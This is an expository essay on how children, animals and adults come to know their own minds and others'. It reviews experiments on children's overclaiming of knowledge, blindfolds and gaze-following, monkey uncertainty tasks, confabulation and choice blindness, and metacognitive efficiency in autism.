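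| Age | Saw no toys: percent who admitted ignorance | Saw two possible toys: percent who admitted ignorance | Looked in the box: percent who said they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 | 97 | 22 | 88 |
| 4 | 84 | 31 | 97 |
| 5 | 80 | 35 | 100 |
| 6 | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Of the 45 children under six who had wrongly claimed to know, only 5 admitted to guessing when the experimenter asked whether they really knew or were just guessing. They seem to have understood the question well enough, since children of the same ages readily admitted ignorance when they had seen no toys.

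In a second experiment, with 101 children, Rohwer and colleagues varied the number of possible toys from two to ten. With ten toys, a guess would be wrong nine times out of ten, yet the children claimed knowledge about as often as they did with two. The researchers conclude that when an answer comes easily to mind, young children mistake that feeling of ease for knowledge and don't consider how likely they are to be wrong.

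Children judge what other people know in the same position more accurately than what they know themselves. In a 1987 study by Beate Sodian and Heinz Wimmer, a child and a puppet both saw two balls of different colors but not which one the experimenter moved to a bag. Only a quarter of four-year-olds said that the puppet knew the color of the ball in the bag, and no five- or six-year-olds did. Rohwer and colleagues argue that this is hard to reconcile with simple simulation. If a child judged the puppet by imagining herself in its place, she should say it has the same knowledge she wrongly claims for herself.

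However, the contrast is smaller within a single study. When Sodian and Wimmer asked four-year-olds about their own knowledge, 35 percent wrongly claimed to know in one experiment and 50 percent in another, compared with 69 percent of four-year-olds in Rohwer and colleagues' study. Differences in procedure may therefore explain some of the apparent difference between self and other.

Rohwer and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that children judge their own knowledge by whether an answer comes easily, and another person's by whether that person has looked. This also explains the opposite mistake, in which children underestimate what someone else knows. Suppose an experimenter takes a ball from a container of blue balls and puts it in a bag. A five-year-old who hasn't seen the ball but has heard where it came from says that she knows its color. She says that another person who has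 heard the same thing doesn't know, because he hasn't looked.

This explanation would fit Carruthers's account, since the child is misreading a cue about herself. But the children's mistakes are weak evidence against introspection. Whether someone knows something depends partly on how she came to believe it, and she can't find that out by examining the belief. A child who guessed that the car is in the box may have become convinced of it. She could then introspect her belief accurately and still be wrong to call it knowledge. So "Do you know?" is a less direct test of introspection than it seems, even when children answer correctly.

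In *Metacognition of Ignorance* (2011), Perner asked whether such children merely have trouble with words like "know" or are unaware of what they don't know. Kim, Paulus and colleagues tried to test this without relying on those words in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* (2016). They told 36 German three- and four-year-olds that a man wanted to know what was in a box, and that they could help him or let the experimenter tell him. The children agreed to help on 63 percent of trials when they knew the answer, 47 percent when they had seen two possible toys and 33 percent when they had seen none. When the experimenter later asked them directly whether they knew, they again overclaimed in the two-toy condition.

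This suggests that children are sensitive to their own ignorance before they can report it. Kim and colleagues' comparison probably exaggerates the gap, though. They scored a refusal to help as correct whenever the child didn't know the answer, but children also refused on more than a third of the trials in which they did know. A child who refused out of shyness would have seemed aware of her ignorance. Nonverbal tests also don't always reveal earlier awareness. In pilot studies by Rohwer and colleagues, children could feed a hidden animal a bone, which suited only a dog, a fish, which suited only a cat, or both to be safe. They lost a star if they chose only one. Children still overestimated their knowledge until school age.

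### Does monitoring oneself lead to reading others?

If children can judge their own certainty before they understand other minds, the first ability may help produce the second. To investigate this, Symeonidou, Doherty and Ross (2025), in *Thinking about thinking*, tested 52 Scottish children three times over about a year, starting at age three or four. To measure metacognition, they showed each child pairs of blurred drawings and asked her to find, for example, the duck. She then pointed to a picture of a sure or an unsure face.

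Two games measured self-control. In one, children had to obey a nice knight and ignore a mean dragon. In the other, they had to say "night" when they saw the sun and "day" when they saw the moon. A third set of tasks tested theory of mind in the broad sense, covering beliefs, knowledge, intentions and hidden feelings, with equal numbers of questions about the child's own mental states and someone else's.

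In the first round, 80 percent of the children passed the metacognition test, 52 percent passed the tests of self-control and 19 percent passed the theory-of-mind tasks. As a group, the children did not score above chance on self-control until the second round, or on theory of mind until the third. Children with better metacognition and self-control also improved more in theory of mind, and metacognition seemed to contribute indirectly, through self-control. Symeonidou and colleagues propose that children first learn that mental states exist by reflecting on their own current states, and can think about other people's views once they have enough self-control to set their own aside.

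Their scoring makes the first step of this sequence doubtful. As they describe it, they took the share of "sure" answers that were right, subtracted the share that were wrong, and counted any score above zero as better than chance. But the children found the right drawing on 67 percent of trials in the first round, so a child who pointed to the sure face every time would have scored 0.34 on average without monitoring her certainty. Many of the children who passed may have done so because they were fairly good at finding the right drawing.

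Even if the abilities do appear in this order, that doesn't show that one depends on the other. Pointing to a sure or unsure face may be easier than working out how a boy feels when he pretends to like a disappointing present. The gap was much smaller for the easiest theory-of-mind task, which 67 percent of children passed in the first round. In that task, the child and a puppet had different opinions about where a cat was hiding.

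Metacognition predicted later theory of mind, which is better evidence of dependence, but the result is not consistent. Children's metacognition in the first round had only a small, nonsignificant relation to their self-control in the second. Symeonidou and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that metacognition and self-control predict theory of mind in Scottish but not Japanese children. If reading others depended on monitoring oneself, the relation should appear in both countries. They suggest that Japanese children may pay more attention to others from the start, which would make the self-first route one of several.

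Other researchers have followed children to test the opposite direction, and several studies found that theory of mind at four or five predicts what children later understand about memory and learning. Kloo et al. (2020), in *Knowing minds*, likewise looked for a link between early perspective taking and later insight into one's own knowledge. Symeonidou and colleagues object that measuring metacognition only at the end biases such a study toward finding that theory of mind came first. The criticism is fair, but even when a study measures both abilities throughout, a shared cause such as general intelligence can look like an effect of one on the other.

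The Scottish children were no better at answering questions about their own past beliefs and intentions than about someone else's. Like the crayon box result, this is compatible with Goldman's and Harris's accounts. Symeonidou and colleagues acknowledge that children could also be using a single ability to understand everyone's mental states, including their own, and a simpler one to monitor how certain they currently are.

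### What a blindfold can teach

Researchers can test whether understanding others depends on one's own experience by giving children a new experience and seeing whether they then expect something different of other people. Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks did this with blindfolds in 2008. Infants often look where an adult turns. At 14 and 18 months, they do this when the adult wears a band around her forehead, but not when the band covers her eyes. At 12 months, they follow her even when it covers her eyes.

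Meltzoff and Brooks let one group of 12-month-olds try on an opaque blindfold, gave a second group a blindfold with a window in it, and gave a third group none. According to *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, which reproduced the results with a computer model, most infants who had worn the opaque blindfold no longer turned when a blindfolded adult did. Infants in the other two groups still turned.

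In the blindfold experiments, all the infants watched the same adult behave in the same way, and only their own experience of the blindfold differed. A rule learned by watching others, such as that people with covered eyes tend not to reach for things, therefore can't explain why the infants reacted differently. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* describes why such rules are a general problem for tests that don't use language. An animal that seems to know what a person can see may be following a rule about open eyes and the direction of the body.

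In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues used this idea to test whether 18-month-olds expect people to act on false beliefs. Some infants wore an opaque blindfold, and others wore an identical-looking one they could see through. The infants then watched a toy change place while a woman wore a blindfold that looked the same. Those who had worn the opaque one looked toward where she would wrongly expect the toy to be, but the others did not. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a similar result for great apes in 2019, using a barrier that some apes had learned was opaque and others had learned was see-through. Dogs, however, did not apply their experience with new barriers to what others could see.

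These results show that infants and apes can use their own experience to predict what others will do, but not that infants represent their own mental states. Someone who has sat behind a pillar at the theater has learned something about the seat, that it has a bad view, and will expect anyone else who sits there to miss part of the play. Similarly, an infant may learn that things disappear when a particular cloth is over the eyes, and expect a person wearing it to lose track of them too, without having to think "I couldn't see".

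Gordon can accept the blindfold results because his kind of simulation doesn't require the infant to think about her own sight. Goldman's does, and nothing in the infant's behavior shows that she has this thought. Even if she did, Carruthers could accept it because the thought is about sight. The experiments could count against him only if infants learned about beliefs or decisions from their own case in a way that interpretation couldn't explain.

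### Could infants start with other people?

Southgate, a developmental cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Copenhagen, has proposed that infants begin with other people's perspectives and gain one of their own later. She wanted to explain why infants seemed to pass looking-based tests of false belief when three-year-olds fail spoken ones. Infants have very little self-control, so they should find it hard to set aside what they know and consider what someone else thinks. She argues that they have little to set aside, because they remember best what others are attending to and don't yet represent themselves as having a view that could conflict with it. She calls this an altercentric bias, the opposite of an egocentric one.

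*Humans start out altercentric*, which tested children aged one to six, proposes that infants first give priority to other people's points of view and rely more on their own as they grow. The traditional view is that infants begin with themselves and use that to learn about others. Southgate's group has reported one early sign of the proposed shift. Eight-month-olds expected an object to be where another person had last seen it, even though the infants had since watched it move. Twelve-month-olds did not make this mistake.

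In 2022, her group also tested toddlers of about 18 months, an age when many children begin to recognize themselves in a mirror. The pupils of those who did widened more, a sign of mental conflict, when they had to anticipate the action of someone who had seen something different. This fits the idea that a child's own perspective begins to interfere with tracking other people's once she has a sense of herself. But recognizing her face in a mirror shows only that a toddler knows what she looks like, and she may not yet know that she has beliefs.

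*Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* uses the proposal to support a mindreading-first account. It suggests that when children spontaneously attend to others' perspectives, they may already be theorizing about minds, and that they later turn this ability on themselves. But according to CORDIS's *How do young children read minds*, a European Union summary of Southgate's own project, the hypothesis was that infants are biased toward whatever other people are attending to and are not thinking about other minds. An infant who remembers a toy because her mother looked at it has learned about the toy, just as the infant with the blindfold may have learned only about the cloth. If so, infants first use other people as guides to the world, and only later attribute mental states to anyone.

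Symeonidou and colleagues found that where metacognition and theory of mind were related at all in the Scottish children, the relation was positive. This complicates the second half of Southgate's account. If a growing sense of self interferes with understanding others, children who reflect more on themselves should do worse on theory-of-mind tests, at least until they have enough self-control. However, the Scottish children were already three or four, so any earlier interference might have passed.

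A larger worry is that the results Southgate set out to explain may not be reliable. According to the educational website Simply Psychology, large replications and a 2019 meta-analysis found weak and inconsistent effects in false-belief tests with infants. Rakoczy (2022) treats it as an open question whether theory of mind has separate implicit and explicit forms. If infants don't track false beliefs, there is no need to explain how they could do so without self-control. Southgate's claim about memory could still be true, because it concerns what infants remember, not what they think others believe.

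The same doubts apply to Senju's experiment and the work on apes, which also measured where their subjects looked. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) discusses a 2016 study in which great apes passed a test of this kind developed for infants. If the test is a poor measure of what infants understand, an ape's success on it is hard to interpret too. These doubts apply less to Meltzoff and Brooks's result, because it concerns whether infants follow someone's gaze and doesn't require them to understand false beliefs.

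### Animals that decline to answer

Some animals behave as though they can tell when they don't know something. In a 2001 experiment, Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a memory test. If they took it and picked the right picture from several, they got a peanut. If they declined, they always got a less attractive food pellet. On some trials they had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take, so they seem to have declined when their memory was poor.

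In 2007, Nate Kornell and colleagues had monkeys bet on their answers. After each answer, a monkey could make a large bet, which won or lost several tokens, or a safe choice that always earned one. Monkeys that had learned to bet sensibly on judgments about what they saw also did so in a memory task, without having to learn again. This suggests that they weren't just avoiding pictures they had lost tokens on before.

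These experiments count against Carruthers's account only if the monkeys were thinking about their own uncertainty and can't read other minds. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Monkeys prefer to steal food from a person who is looking away, so they may understand something about what others see, though they have generally failed tests of false belief.

The other assumption is harder to assess. Suppose a right answer earns two pellets, a wrong answer earns none and declining earns one. If the monkey has a 70 percent chance of being right, answering earns 1.4 pellets on average, so it should answer. If the chance is 40 percent, answering earns 0.8 on average, so it should decline. To do well, the monkey needs a signal that rises and falls with its chance of success. Just as a gambler can fold a weak hand without thinking about his own mind, the monkey can use this signal without representing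 it as uncertainty or thinking of itself as capable of uncertainty.

A defender of animal metacognition can answer that the gambler sees his cards, whereas the monkey in Hampton's experiment had to decide whether to take the test before seeing it. The difference between a good trial and a bad one therefore lay in the monkey's own memory. This shows that the signal came from memory, but not that the monkey was thinking about remembering. How quickly and easily a memory comes back, which psychologists call fluency, could move the monkey toward or away from the test without any such thought. Rohwer and colleagues think a similar feeling misleads five-year-olds about the toy in the box. If so, the children misinterpret the feeling, whereas the monkey may act on it without interpreting it.

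Carruthers and Williams now accept that animals have an "unknown" signal, which could have existed long before any creature attributed a belief to anyone. The remaining disagreement is whether people's judgments about themselves grew out of such signals or use a separate ability. Researchers could investigate this by having people make the same kind of bets as the monkeys while a second task occupies their minds.

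## Errors adults make about themselves and about others

Unlike infants and monkeys, adults can say what they were thinking, and an experimenter who has set up the situation can sometimes tell that they are wrong. The kind of mistake they make is a clue to how they reached the answer. If people learn their own attitudes by interpreting their words, feelings and circumstances, they should make mistakes when these are misleading. If they read other people by simulating them, they should tend to mistakenly attribute their own beliefs and wishes to others.

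### Reasons for choosing stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. In another survey, 378 people who judged four different nightgowns also favored the right. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

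In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when the experimenter later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the words raised the rate of expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the words had probably influenced them. But for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the students who reported one outnumbered those actually influenced by more than two to one.

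Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible, without observing the process that led to the choice. If so, an outsider should be able to explain them equally well. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on a job applicant. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her an excellent academic record, mentioned that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each of the five factors had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, predicted how each factor would affect a reader's ratings.

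| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy toward clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Readers accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but outsiders were just as accurate, presumably because everyone knows that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider given a general description of the situation.

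This is a sensible standard, but the experiment is a weak application of it. Each correlation compares only five averages, which can conceal differences between individuals. If the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant less and another like the applicant more, both could report this correctly while the average effect was close to zero. Critics who reanalyzed the data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

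The shoppers also may not have been wrong about an attitude. A woman who says she chose a pair because it was sheerer is wrong about the cause of her choice, but Nichols and Stich think people have to work out such causes by reasoning. Carruthers's argument requires her to be wrong about what she believed. He can say that she only thinks she judged the pair to be sheerer. But she may really have judged it so, because looking at it last made it seem sheerer. She would then know her judgment and be ignorant only of its cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that skeptics who cite the stockings are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal.

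### Decisions and opinions people never had

Some patients with a "split brain" seem to be wrong about their own intentions. Surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. The right half processes what appears on the left side of vision, while the left half usually controls speech. In a well-known case from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, an experimenter flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient got up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke. The hemisphere that controlled his speech had not received the word and had apparently supplied an intention that would explain his walking.

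Once he was standing, the patient may have formed a real intention to get a Coke, in which case he was wrong only about why he had stood up. This is hard to rule out because nobody has an independent record of what his left hemisphere intended.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental program had continued its work. The year before, they had published a new method that uses sleight of hand to give people something other than what they chose. An experimenter shows a participant two photographs of faces and asks which is more attractive. The experimenter then hands over the chosen photograph and asks the participant to explain the choice, but on some trials secretly substitutes the rejected photograph.

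In choice blindness experiments, people chose between two photographed faces and were sometimes shown the rejected face when asked to explain their choice. They missed most of these switches and explained choices they had not made, which Johansson and Hall call choice blindness. Some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The explanations of switched photographs were about as emotional, specific and certain as the explanations of real choices.

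A man who says he chose a face for its earrings, when the face he chose had none, cannot be remembering his reason. He has interpreted a misleading cue, the photograph in his hand. But he is talking about a preference he expressed seconds earlier, and by now he may like the face he is holding. His mistake is closer to that of the child who says she always thought the crayon box held candles than to a mistake about what he currently prefers.

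The same problem affects a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe. George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, three like-minded students discussed busing with a fourth, who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued for the opposite view. Most of those who had supported busing changed sides. Goethals and Reckman then asked what they had originally thought, and reminded them that the experimenters could check. On average, the former supporters recalled having been against it. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. These errors were about past opinions, and the students who had changed their minds may have been entirely right about what they now thought.

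To argue that people make errors about their current attitudes, Carruthers relies partly on experiments with head movements. In 1980, Gary Wells and Richard Petty had students nod or shake their heads while listening to a broadcast about tuition fees, supposedly to test the headphones. Those who nodded agreed more with what they heard. Pablo Briñol and Petty found in 2003 that nodding had the reverse effect when the arguments were weak. They suggest that nodding makes people more confident in their own thoughts, which are mostly objections when the argument is weak.

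Carruthers can explain the students' reports by saying that people interpret their own nods as a sign that they agree with their thoughts, much as they would interpret someone else's. But nodding may have made the students more confident, and they may have reported that confidence accurately. To show that they misread themselves, a researcher would need to measure their beliefs without relying on what they said.

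Some older experiments did have a second measure. In 1967, Stuart Valins and Alice Ray played sounds to people who were afraid of snakes and who believed they were hearing their own heartbeats. The heartbeats sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds without thinking they were heartbeats, but they did not report being any less afraid. Nisbett and Wilson take this to mean that people can be unaware of a change in their own motives. This is awkward for Carruthers, because fear is partly a feeling and he thinks people can introspect feelings. But the participants may have become braver without becoming less afraid.

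### The argument from confabulation

Psychologists call a false account confabulation when the person giving it sincerely believes it and doesn't realize that she has made it up. Carruthers uses such cases to argue that people never introspect their attitudes. The argument has five steps:

1. People sometimes attribute to themselves beliefs or intentions they don't have, because they have interpreted misleading evidence.
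2. They don't notice that they are interpreting. Their reports seem to them as direct as any others.
3. The fact that ordinary reports seem direct is therefore no evidence that people introspect their attitudes.
4. There is no other good evidence that they do, and an account with one process is simpler than an account with two.
5. People therefore probably always learn their attitudes by interpretation.

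The experiments on choices, nodding and divided brains support the first step of Carruthers's argument less firmly than he suggests, because many participants may have been wrong only about a cause or about the past. Still, it would be surprising if people never misread their own current attitudes, and most of his critics accept that people sometimes interpret themselves.

Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, attack the second step. They point out that nobody has systematically asked people who confabulate whether they think they are introspecting. The published anecdotes suggest that these people are often unsure. In one experiment, men who believed a pill was causing their racing hearts tolerated far stronger electric shocks. When the experimenter asked one of them why, he began, "Gee, I don't really know," before recalling that he used to build radios.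 Joe, a split-brain patient, saw a saw with his right hemisphere and a hammer with his left, and drew a saw with his left hand. He said he had seen a hammer, and when asked why he had drawn a saw, he said, "I dunno."

People are confident when they say what they are thinking, so Fiala and Nichols take this hesitancy as a hint of a different mechanism, though they accept that anecdotes can't establish this. The choice blindness results count against them, because participants sounded no less certain when their explanations were false. People can also be hesitant just because they have little evidence. They are sure that a man running for a departing bus wants to catch it but unsure why he is frowning, and nobody concludes that they use two mechanisms to understand him.

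The third step follows if the second is right, but like Gopnik's chess comparison, it only removes one reason to believe in introspection. Some people remember a childhood birthday only because they have seen photographs of it, and the memory feels no different from their other memories. This doesn't show that all memories come from photographs, since people also remember things nobody photographed. Carruthers's conclusion similarly depends on whether people know their attitudes when they have nothing to interpret, which is the subject of his fourth step.

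Goldman, as well as Nichols and Stich, can say that people introspect their attitudes when they can and interpret themselves the rest of the time. Carruthers answers that mistakes occur where the available cues would mislead anyone who relied on them, as his theory predicts. A theory with two methods must also explain why introspection fails in just those cases. If the man who got up to walk could introspect his intentions, he should have found no intention to get a Coke and been puzzled. Joe was puzzled, as a patient with working introspection should be, but a patient who interpreted himself and could think of no good reason to draw a saw would be puzzled too.

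The pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because psychologists find these mistakes by giving people misleading cues, such as a switched photograph or a false heartbeat, and recording the errors. Almost any collection of errors gathered this way will follow misleading cues. If people also make other kinds of mistakes about their attitudes, perhaps because an inner detector sometimes misfires, psychologists are unlikely to find them this way. Carruthers would have better evidence if mistakes in ordinary life, where nobody has arranged the cues, showed the same pattern.

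### Checking reports that seem accurate

Hurlburt's method, in which people report what they were experiencing just before a beeper sounded, comes closest to sampling ordinary life. Suppose a woman was looking at a cereal box in a supermarket and reports wondering, without words, whether it was worth the price. Carruthers's claim that people infer their wordless thoughts from their circumstances is easy to believe here, since a stranger in the same aisle might have guessed as much. It is harder to believe if she reports wondering whether her sister had forgiven her. Carruthers would have to suppose that she had some other cue, such as a brief feeling of unease or an image of her sister's face that she forgot when the beeper sounded.

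It is quite possible that she forgot, and forgetting would also undermine the claim that she had no image. The dispute is difficult to resolve because the woman's report in the beeper study is the only record of what she was thinking, so nobody can check it. In the stocking survey, by contrast, the experimenters knew that the pairs were identical.

Arithmetic allows a better check. Nichols and Stich cite research in which people thought aloud while multiplying 36 by 24. There are only a few sensible ways to do this, such as adding 720 and 144, so a researcher can compare the steps a person reports with those the problem requires and with her final answer. A good match is strong evidence that she reported her thoughts correctly. But Carruthers can say, as he can about the strings of letters, that she interpreted her inner speech.

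Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, devised a way to check people's accounts of more everyday decisions. In five studies, participants chose between options that differed in several respects, such as rental homes, and then said how they thought they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to work out how each person had actually chosen. One person might weigh every feature against every other, while another might consider only the most important. Because the method scores each person separately, it avoids the problem with Nisbett and Bellows's averages.

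Accuracy on such a measure is not enough to show introspection. A woman who has just made a long series of choices may have noticed that she kept taking the cheaper apartment. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, she would have to do better than an outsider who had watched her choose. Even if she did, Carruthers could reply that she had felt a pang at each high rent and the outsider had not. So the comparison could refute Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people are no better than observers without refuting Carruthers's view.

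A student thesis, Farber (2026), found very little self-knowledge about food. In the study, 471 people made 27 choices between two foods, then ranked nine nutritional and sensory attributes by importance. Only 12.9 percent ranked first the attribute calculated to have mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11 percent expected from random guessing. However, 27 choices are not many for estimating the influence of nine attributes, so the calculation may often have identified the wrong one. The measure is also strict, because a person for whom two attributes matter almost equally counts as wrong if she puts them in the wrong order.

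### Mistaking other people for oneself

Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people judge what others think by starting from their own view and adjusting it until the answer seems plausible. In their experiments, participants judged how someone who lacked information they had would see the same situation. They took longer to say that the other person would see it differently than to say he would see it the same way. Time pressure made their answers more egocentric, and a reward for accuracy made them less so.

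In another experiment published that year, Epley, Carey Morewedge and Boaz Keysar had children and their parents move objects as directed by another person, who could not see some of the objects. When a hidden object fitted the instruction best, adults first looked at it about as quickly as children did, although the director could not have meant it. The adults then corrected themselves faster. Growing up seems to have made them better at correcting for their own perspective, though they still started from it.

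Simulation theory explains these findings well, since simulators have to keep their own beliefs out of the simulation, which takes time and effort. But someone who uses a theory of mind would also often be wise to start from her own views. Suppose a woman has to estimate how many of her colleagues like olives and knows only that she does. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that her own taste is a sample of one, which is better than no sample. If, as Leslie proposes, people assume by default that others' beliefs are true, they would also make egocentric errors, especially when in a hurry.

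Even if simulation causes these errors, they provide little evidence about self-knowledge. A host who forgets to tell his guests where the light switch is treats them as if they knew what he knows. He can do this without thinking about his own knowledge. Egocentric errors therefore fit Gordon's theory, which has no introspective step, as well as they fit Goldman's.

### Mistakes that simulation should not produce

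In *Against Simulation* (2005), the cognitive neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe argued that many errors about other people are not biased toward the predictor's own traits. If people predicted others by using their own minds as a model, their predictions should reflect their own quirks. Yet people often expect others to be more rational or more selfish than they are themselves. In a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, for example, husbands and wives expected each other to claim too much credit for good things in the marriage and accept too little blame for bad ones, but both tended to accept a generous share of responsibility for the good and the bad. Saxe thinks such predictions come from a mistaken theory of how people's minds work.

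According to Nisbett and Wilson, Bibb Latané and John Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Participants consistently denied that the others had influenced them. Latané and Darley also described the experiments to people who had not taken part and asked them to predict the results. These people said the presence of others would make no difference to anyone, themselves included. If they had simulated the situation successfully, they should have felt some of the same reluctance to act.

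A simulationist can answer that people who mispredict started from the wrong inputs. Reading that someone is having a seizure in the next room is very different from hearing it while everyone else stays calm. A reader who doesn't imagine the others' calm will not imagine being held back by it. This answer is plausible, but it could excuse almost any wrong prediction unless the simulationist can say beforehand which inputs will be missing. Researchers could test it by letting people watch a recording made from a bystander's seat before they predict. If their predictions improved, the problem was probably in what they had imagined. If they still expected the witnesses to make no difference, Saxe's explanation would look better.

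Goldman can also agree with Saxe about the married couples, because he accepts that people use theories as well as simulation. Her argument is more damaging to the view that people read others only by simulation.

Latané and Darley's results fit Gopnik's and Carruthers's accounts well, since people made the same mistake about themselves and about others. The close agreement between readers and outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment fits them for the same reason. But the agreement doesn't show that either group used a theory. An outsider who is asked how spilled coffee would affect her liking for a job applicant might imagine reading about the spill and see how she reacts. A reader who no longer remembers what influenced her might do the same.

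## Autism, divided attention and brain imaging

Another way to test whether people use the same ability to know their own minds and to read others' is to look for people who can do only one of these things well. Psychologists call this pattern a dissociation. A man who goes deaf can still see, for example, so hearing and sight must depend on at least partly different things. A single dissociation can mislead, because the surviving ability may be easier to exercise, as when a tired student passes an easy exam and fails a hard one. It is harder to explain dissociations in both directions this way, with some people losing only the first ability and others only the second.

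Nichols and Stich expect to find some people who can't read other people's minds but know their own attitudes, and others who can read minds but don't know their own attitudes. Goldman expects to find only the first group, and Carruthers expects neither, at least for beliefs and decisions.

Conclusions are harder to draw when self-knowledge and mindreading fail together. A disorder might damage two separate mechanisms at once, or damage something that both need, such as attention. Even if people use one system for both purposes, this doesn't show which use came first. Evidence of shared resources therefore counts against Nichols and Stich but not against Goldman, who also expects sharing because he thinks people use introspection whenever they simulate someone else.

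### Measuring how well people know when they are right

Most of the experiments measure whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose three students each look at 100 pairs of patches and judge which patch in each pair contains more dots. Each student is right 75 times and says "I'm confident" 60 times.

| Student | Right answers among 60 confident ones | Right answers among 40 unsure ones | Metacognitive efficiency |
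|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 51 | 24 | about 1 |
| Ben | 48 | 27 | about 0.5 |
| Carl | 45 | 30 | 0 |

Carl is right three-quarters of the time whether or not he feels confident, so his confidence doesn't help predict when he is right. Ana's confidence predicts her accuracy about as well as the evidence behind her choices allows.

To measure this, researchers calculate d′ ("d-prime"), which is how well someone tells the patches apart. It is 0 for someone who guesses and about 1.35 for these students. They then work out what d′ an ideal judge would need for his confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the student's does. This is meta-d′, and dividing it by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. They divide by d′ because an easier task makes anyone's confidence look more accurate. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance if someone notices a slip just after making it.

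Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, report that researchers regard this ratio as the gold standard but that it has known flaws. People who tend to give high ratings can get inflated ratios, and so can people who see a mixture of easy and hard trials, because they can use the difficulty to judge how confident to be. The ratio can also become extreme when d′ is small. For example, someone with a d′ of 0.1 and a meta-d′ of −0.5 has a ratio of −5, which can pull down a whole group's average.

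### Confidence and betting in autism

Autistic people tend to have difficulty with tests of mindreading, so several theorists have used autism to test what happens to self-knowledge when mindreading is impaired. Goldman, and Nichols and Stich, predicted that self-knowledge would be intact. Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues (2020) predicted in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* that it would be impaired too.

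Their first experiment compared 25 autistic children and teenagers with 25 others of similar age and IQ. On each trial, participants saw two patches and chose the lighter blue one or, in another version, the one with more pixels. In the implicit task, they then picked either a triangle, which won them 30 points if they had chosen correctly and lost them 30 if they hadn't, or a circle, which won or lost them 10. In the explicit task, they instead answered "Are you confident?", with the same payoff for "yes" as for the triangle and for "no" as for the circle. The main difference was therefore that in the explicit task participants had to answer a question about themselves.

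The groups were equally good at choosing between the patches. On the explicit task, meta-d′ averaged 0.88 in the autistic group and 1.36 in the other group, and efficiency averaged 0.51 and 1.45, respectively. On the betting task, meta-d′ was 0.91 in the autistic group and 1.03 in the other, and efficiency did not differ significantly. Nicholson and colleagues concluded that autism impairs judgments about one's own mind, and that people can bet sensibly without making such judgments. The second conclusion supports Carruthers's view of the betting monkeys.

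The evidence that autism affected one task more than the other is borderline (p = 0.05). It also depends partly on an odd result in the non-autistic group, whose efficiency when betting averaged only 0.60 and varied enormously between individuals. The payoffs may have contributed. A guess between two patches is right half the time, so a participant loses nothing on average by always picking the triangle, and has reason to pick the circle only if she thinks she is probably wrong. Many of the bets may have reflected how much a child disliked losing points.

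If confidence judgments draw on mindreading, people who are better at one should also be better at the other. Nicholson and colleagues used two tests of mindreading. In one, participants described silent films in which two triangles move as if, for example, one were deceiving the other. In the other, they saw a photograph of a person's eyes and chose a word for what the person was thinking or feeling. Efficiency on the explicit task correlated weakly with scores on the films (r = 0.24), and the correlation was significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only a relation in the predicted direction. There was almost no correlation with scores on the photographs (r = 0.06). The researchers acknowledge that they would have needed about 90 people to detect a correlation of the size found in earlier studies.

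### Occupying the mindreading system

Autistic and non-autistic people may differ in many ways besides mindreading. Nicholson and colleagues therefore tried to make mindreading temporarily difficult for some students by giving them a second task that required it. Of the 160 students, half did the betting task and half did the confidence task. In each half, 40 students did only that task, and the other 40 also listened to actors speaking short phrases and chose which of two words described the speaker's state of mind. For example, after hearing "That's not what I was told", they had to choose "uneasy" over "provoked".

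The second task hardly changed meta-d′ for betting, which was 1.38 without it and 1.33 with it. On the confidence task, meta-d′ fell from 1.76 to 1.13, although the students chose between the patches about as well as before.

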